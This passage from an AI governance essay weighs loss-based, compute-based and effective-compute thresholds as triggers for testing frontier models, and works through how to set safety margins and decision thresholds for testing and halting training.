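How much a limit would slow progress depends on how far models can improve at the same loss. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this from 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. He measured each base model's loss on new text, corrected for tokenizers, and fitted

ECI score = a + b · loss + c · release date

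The constant c, the yearly gain among models with the same loss, was 6.9 points (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). That is 52% (interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year that the best open reasoning models gained overall. The result was about the same with web text, code or a mixture of other data, so Ivanov doubts that OpenAI's choice of code matters much.

Even this ratio depends on a reference. Epoch AI's method gives 16.6 points a year for the frontier that includes closed models, and 6.9 points is 42% of that. The compute equivalent of a 6.9-point yearly gain also depends on the reference. It is 2.8 times the compute if calculated from the slope of the public Llama 2 scores, and 7.3 times if calculated from that of Llama 3.1. A model held at a fixed loss for a year could therefore pass a fourfold effective-compute trigger under the Llama 3.1 reference but stay below it under the Llama 2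 reference.

Ivanov concludes that if the result carries over to closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress, because developers would shift effort from pretraining to post-training and progress at a fixed loss would be faster than in his data. But it could also be slower, since reinforcement learning may depend on regular improvements in the base model and its gains could stop without them. Larsen and colleagues, however, think it plausible that existing base models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through post-training alone. Nobody has yet deliberately held loss fixed at the frontier, so the 52% is a useful estimate of what has happened but not an upper bound on how much a limit could slow progress.

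### The case for keeping compute as a trigger

Raw compute is a poor measure of ability, but it is the only one of these units that an auditor can check. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* adds that developers can estimate it before training, when no model exists to test, and that a high threshold spares universities and small companies. The article therefore recommends using compute to select models for closer examination, with a mechanism for updating the threshold.

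In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose a way to audit a whole company's compute. The company would log the hours, type of work, model and data for every job on its chips, and publish totals by type of work. They argue that extra safeguards could keep the error to about 6% even if the company tried to cheat. Nobody has shown that this figure is attainable, but it is far smaller than the errors in effective compute, where changing the reference family can double a result.

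Compute thresholds are weak because they rely on training compute to indicate ability. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he also said that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone misses some capable models, and that relying on it left an incident involving Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes its training is more efficient.

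If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, progress cancels the effect of lowering a compute threshold tenfold in ln 10/ln 6 = 1.3 years. At threefold a year this takes 2.1 years, and at sixteenfold only ten months. A law with a fixed threshold therefore needs a schedule for revising it, and that schedule depends on the disputed rate of progress. Epoch AI and its co-authors doubt that revision alone would be enough, because reinforcement learning, distillation and synthetic data also change how much ability each FLOP produces.

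backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reads the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones might soon be able to train dangerous models. A reply by Vladimir Nesov narrows the claim. "Most" Claude models is consistent with the strongest, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The disclosure is thus better evidence that 10²⁶ is too high for a filter than that compute has stopped mattering at the very top.

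Effective compute can work as a second trigger beside raw compute. It reflects improvements in method that a FLOP count misses, and it can be used even if no one has anticipated the specific danger. Its errors are tolerable because the trigger leads only to a test of the dangerous ability itself. Larsen's preferred alternative, a rise of a few points on a simple benchmark, avoids the conversion into compute, but it depends on the choice of benchmark and stops working once the benchmark saturates.

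### Setting a margin

A developer that knows how far plausible references disagree can move the trigger to allow for it. Suppose a policy requires tests after a fourfold rise, and other plausible references give rises up to 1.4 times higher or lower than the developer's own. A measured rise of 2.9 could then be a rise of 2.9 × 1.4 = 4 on another reference. To be sure of testing before any plausible reference reaches four, the developer should act at

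4/1.4 = 2.86

or about 2.9. The general rule is to divide the trigger by the largest plausible disagreement.

Even a modest difference in slope can produce a disagreement of 1.4. Families A and B, whose slopes differed by a fifth, disagree by about this factor when one shows a fourfold rise, because the other shows a 5.7-fold rise (4^1.25 = 5.7). When different slopes cause the disagreement, it shrinks for smaller rises, so the exact trigger is 4^(1/1.25) = 3.0. Dividing by 1.4 gives 2.9, which is slightly stricter than necessary, but this method is simpler and also covers disagreements with other causes.

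The margin also has to cover measurement error. In the fitted-curve example, an error of 0.01 in the target's loss changed the equivalent by a factor of 1.33. If both errors can push the estimate in the same direction, the developer should divide the threshold by 1.4 × 1.33 = 1.86 and act at 2.15. If the errors are independent and typical rather than worst-case, their logarithms combine as the square root of the sum of squares, which gives a factor of 1.55 and a trigger of 2.6.

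An earlier trigger means more tests. The number of triggers in a year is the logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows that year, divided by the logarithm of the trigger, so lowering the trigger from 4 to 2.86 adds about a third more tests, however fast progress is. If effective compute rises 27-fold a year (4.5-fold from compute and sixfold from methods), the interval between tests falls only from 5.0 months to 3.8. If Phi is the alternative to the Llama-2 reference, the fitted slopes differ by a factor of about two, so the trigger has to fall to 2.0 and the number of tests doubles. If the plausible references disagree even more, a company might as well test every new model.

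The same method applies to the pace of progress. With a margin of 1.4, a threshold of two should trigger action when the estimate reaches 1.43. METR's main estimate of 1.9 is well above that, and even the 1.4 it estimates using all developers' models is about equal to it. Under this rule, the remaining uncertainty about whether Anthropic had reached a factor of two was no reason to wait.

How large a margin should be depends on which mistake costs more. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, face a similar choice in deciding which uses of compute to restrict, and prefer false alarms to misses. For a trigger, the preference can have a number. Let p be the probability that the true rise is above four, and let a missed test cost L times as much as an unnecessary one. Testing is the cheaper choice when

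p · L > 1 − p, or p > 1/(1 + L)

Suppose the logarithm of the true rise is normally distributed around the measured one, and a factor of 1.4 is one standard deviation. The measured rise at which to act is then:

| Cost of a miss ÷ cost of a false alarm | Act when p exceeds | Measured rise at which to act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 75% | 5.0 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.0 |
| 5 | 17% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 2.3 |
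| 100 | 1.0% | 1.8 |

So a trigger at 2.9 is about right if a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems low for safety tests. An unnecessary round of tests takes staff time and computing, and perhaps delays work by some weeks. But if a round is missed, a company can end up using or selling a model whose dangerous abilities it has not examined. At twice the earlier pace, a three-month delay in testing allows as much progress as six months did before.

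For a halt, the harms of acting too early and too late are closer in size. Stopping a training run too early wastes a large investment, gives an advantage to competitors who continue, and may push developers towards the methods that Kaplan considers riskier. If a mistaken halt were three times as harmful as a late one, the developer should wait until its measured rise reached 5. The same uncertain measurement can therefore justify testing at 2.3 but not halting until 5. Between those values, the developer should use the test results to decide whether to halt.
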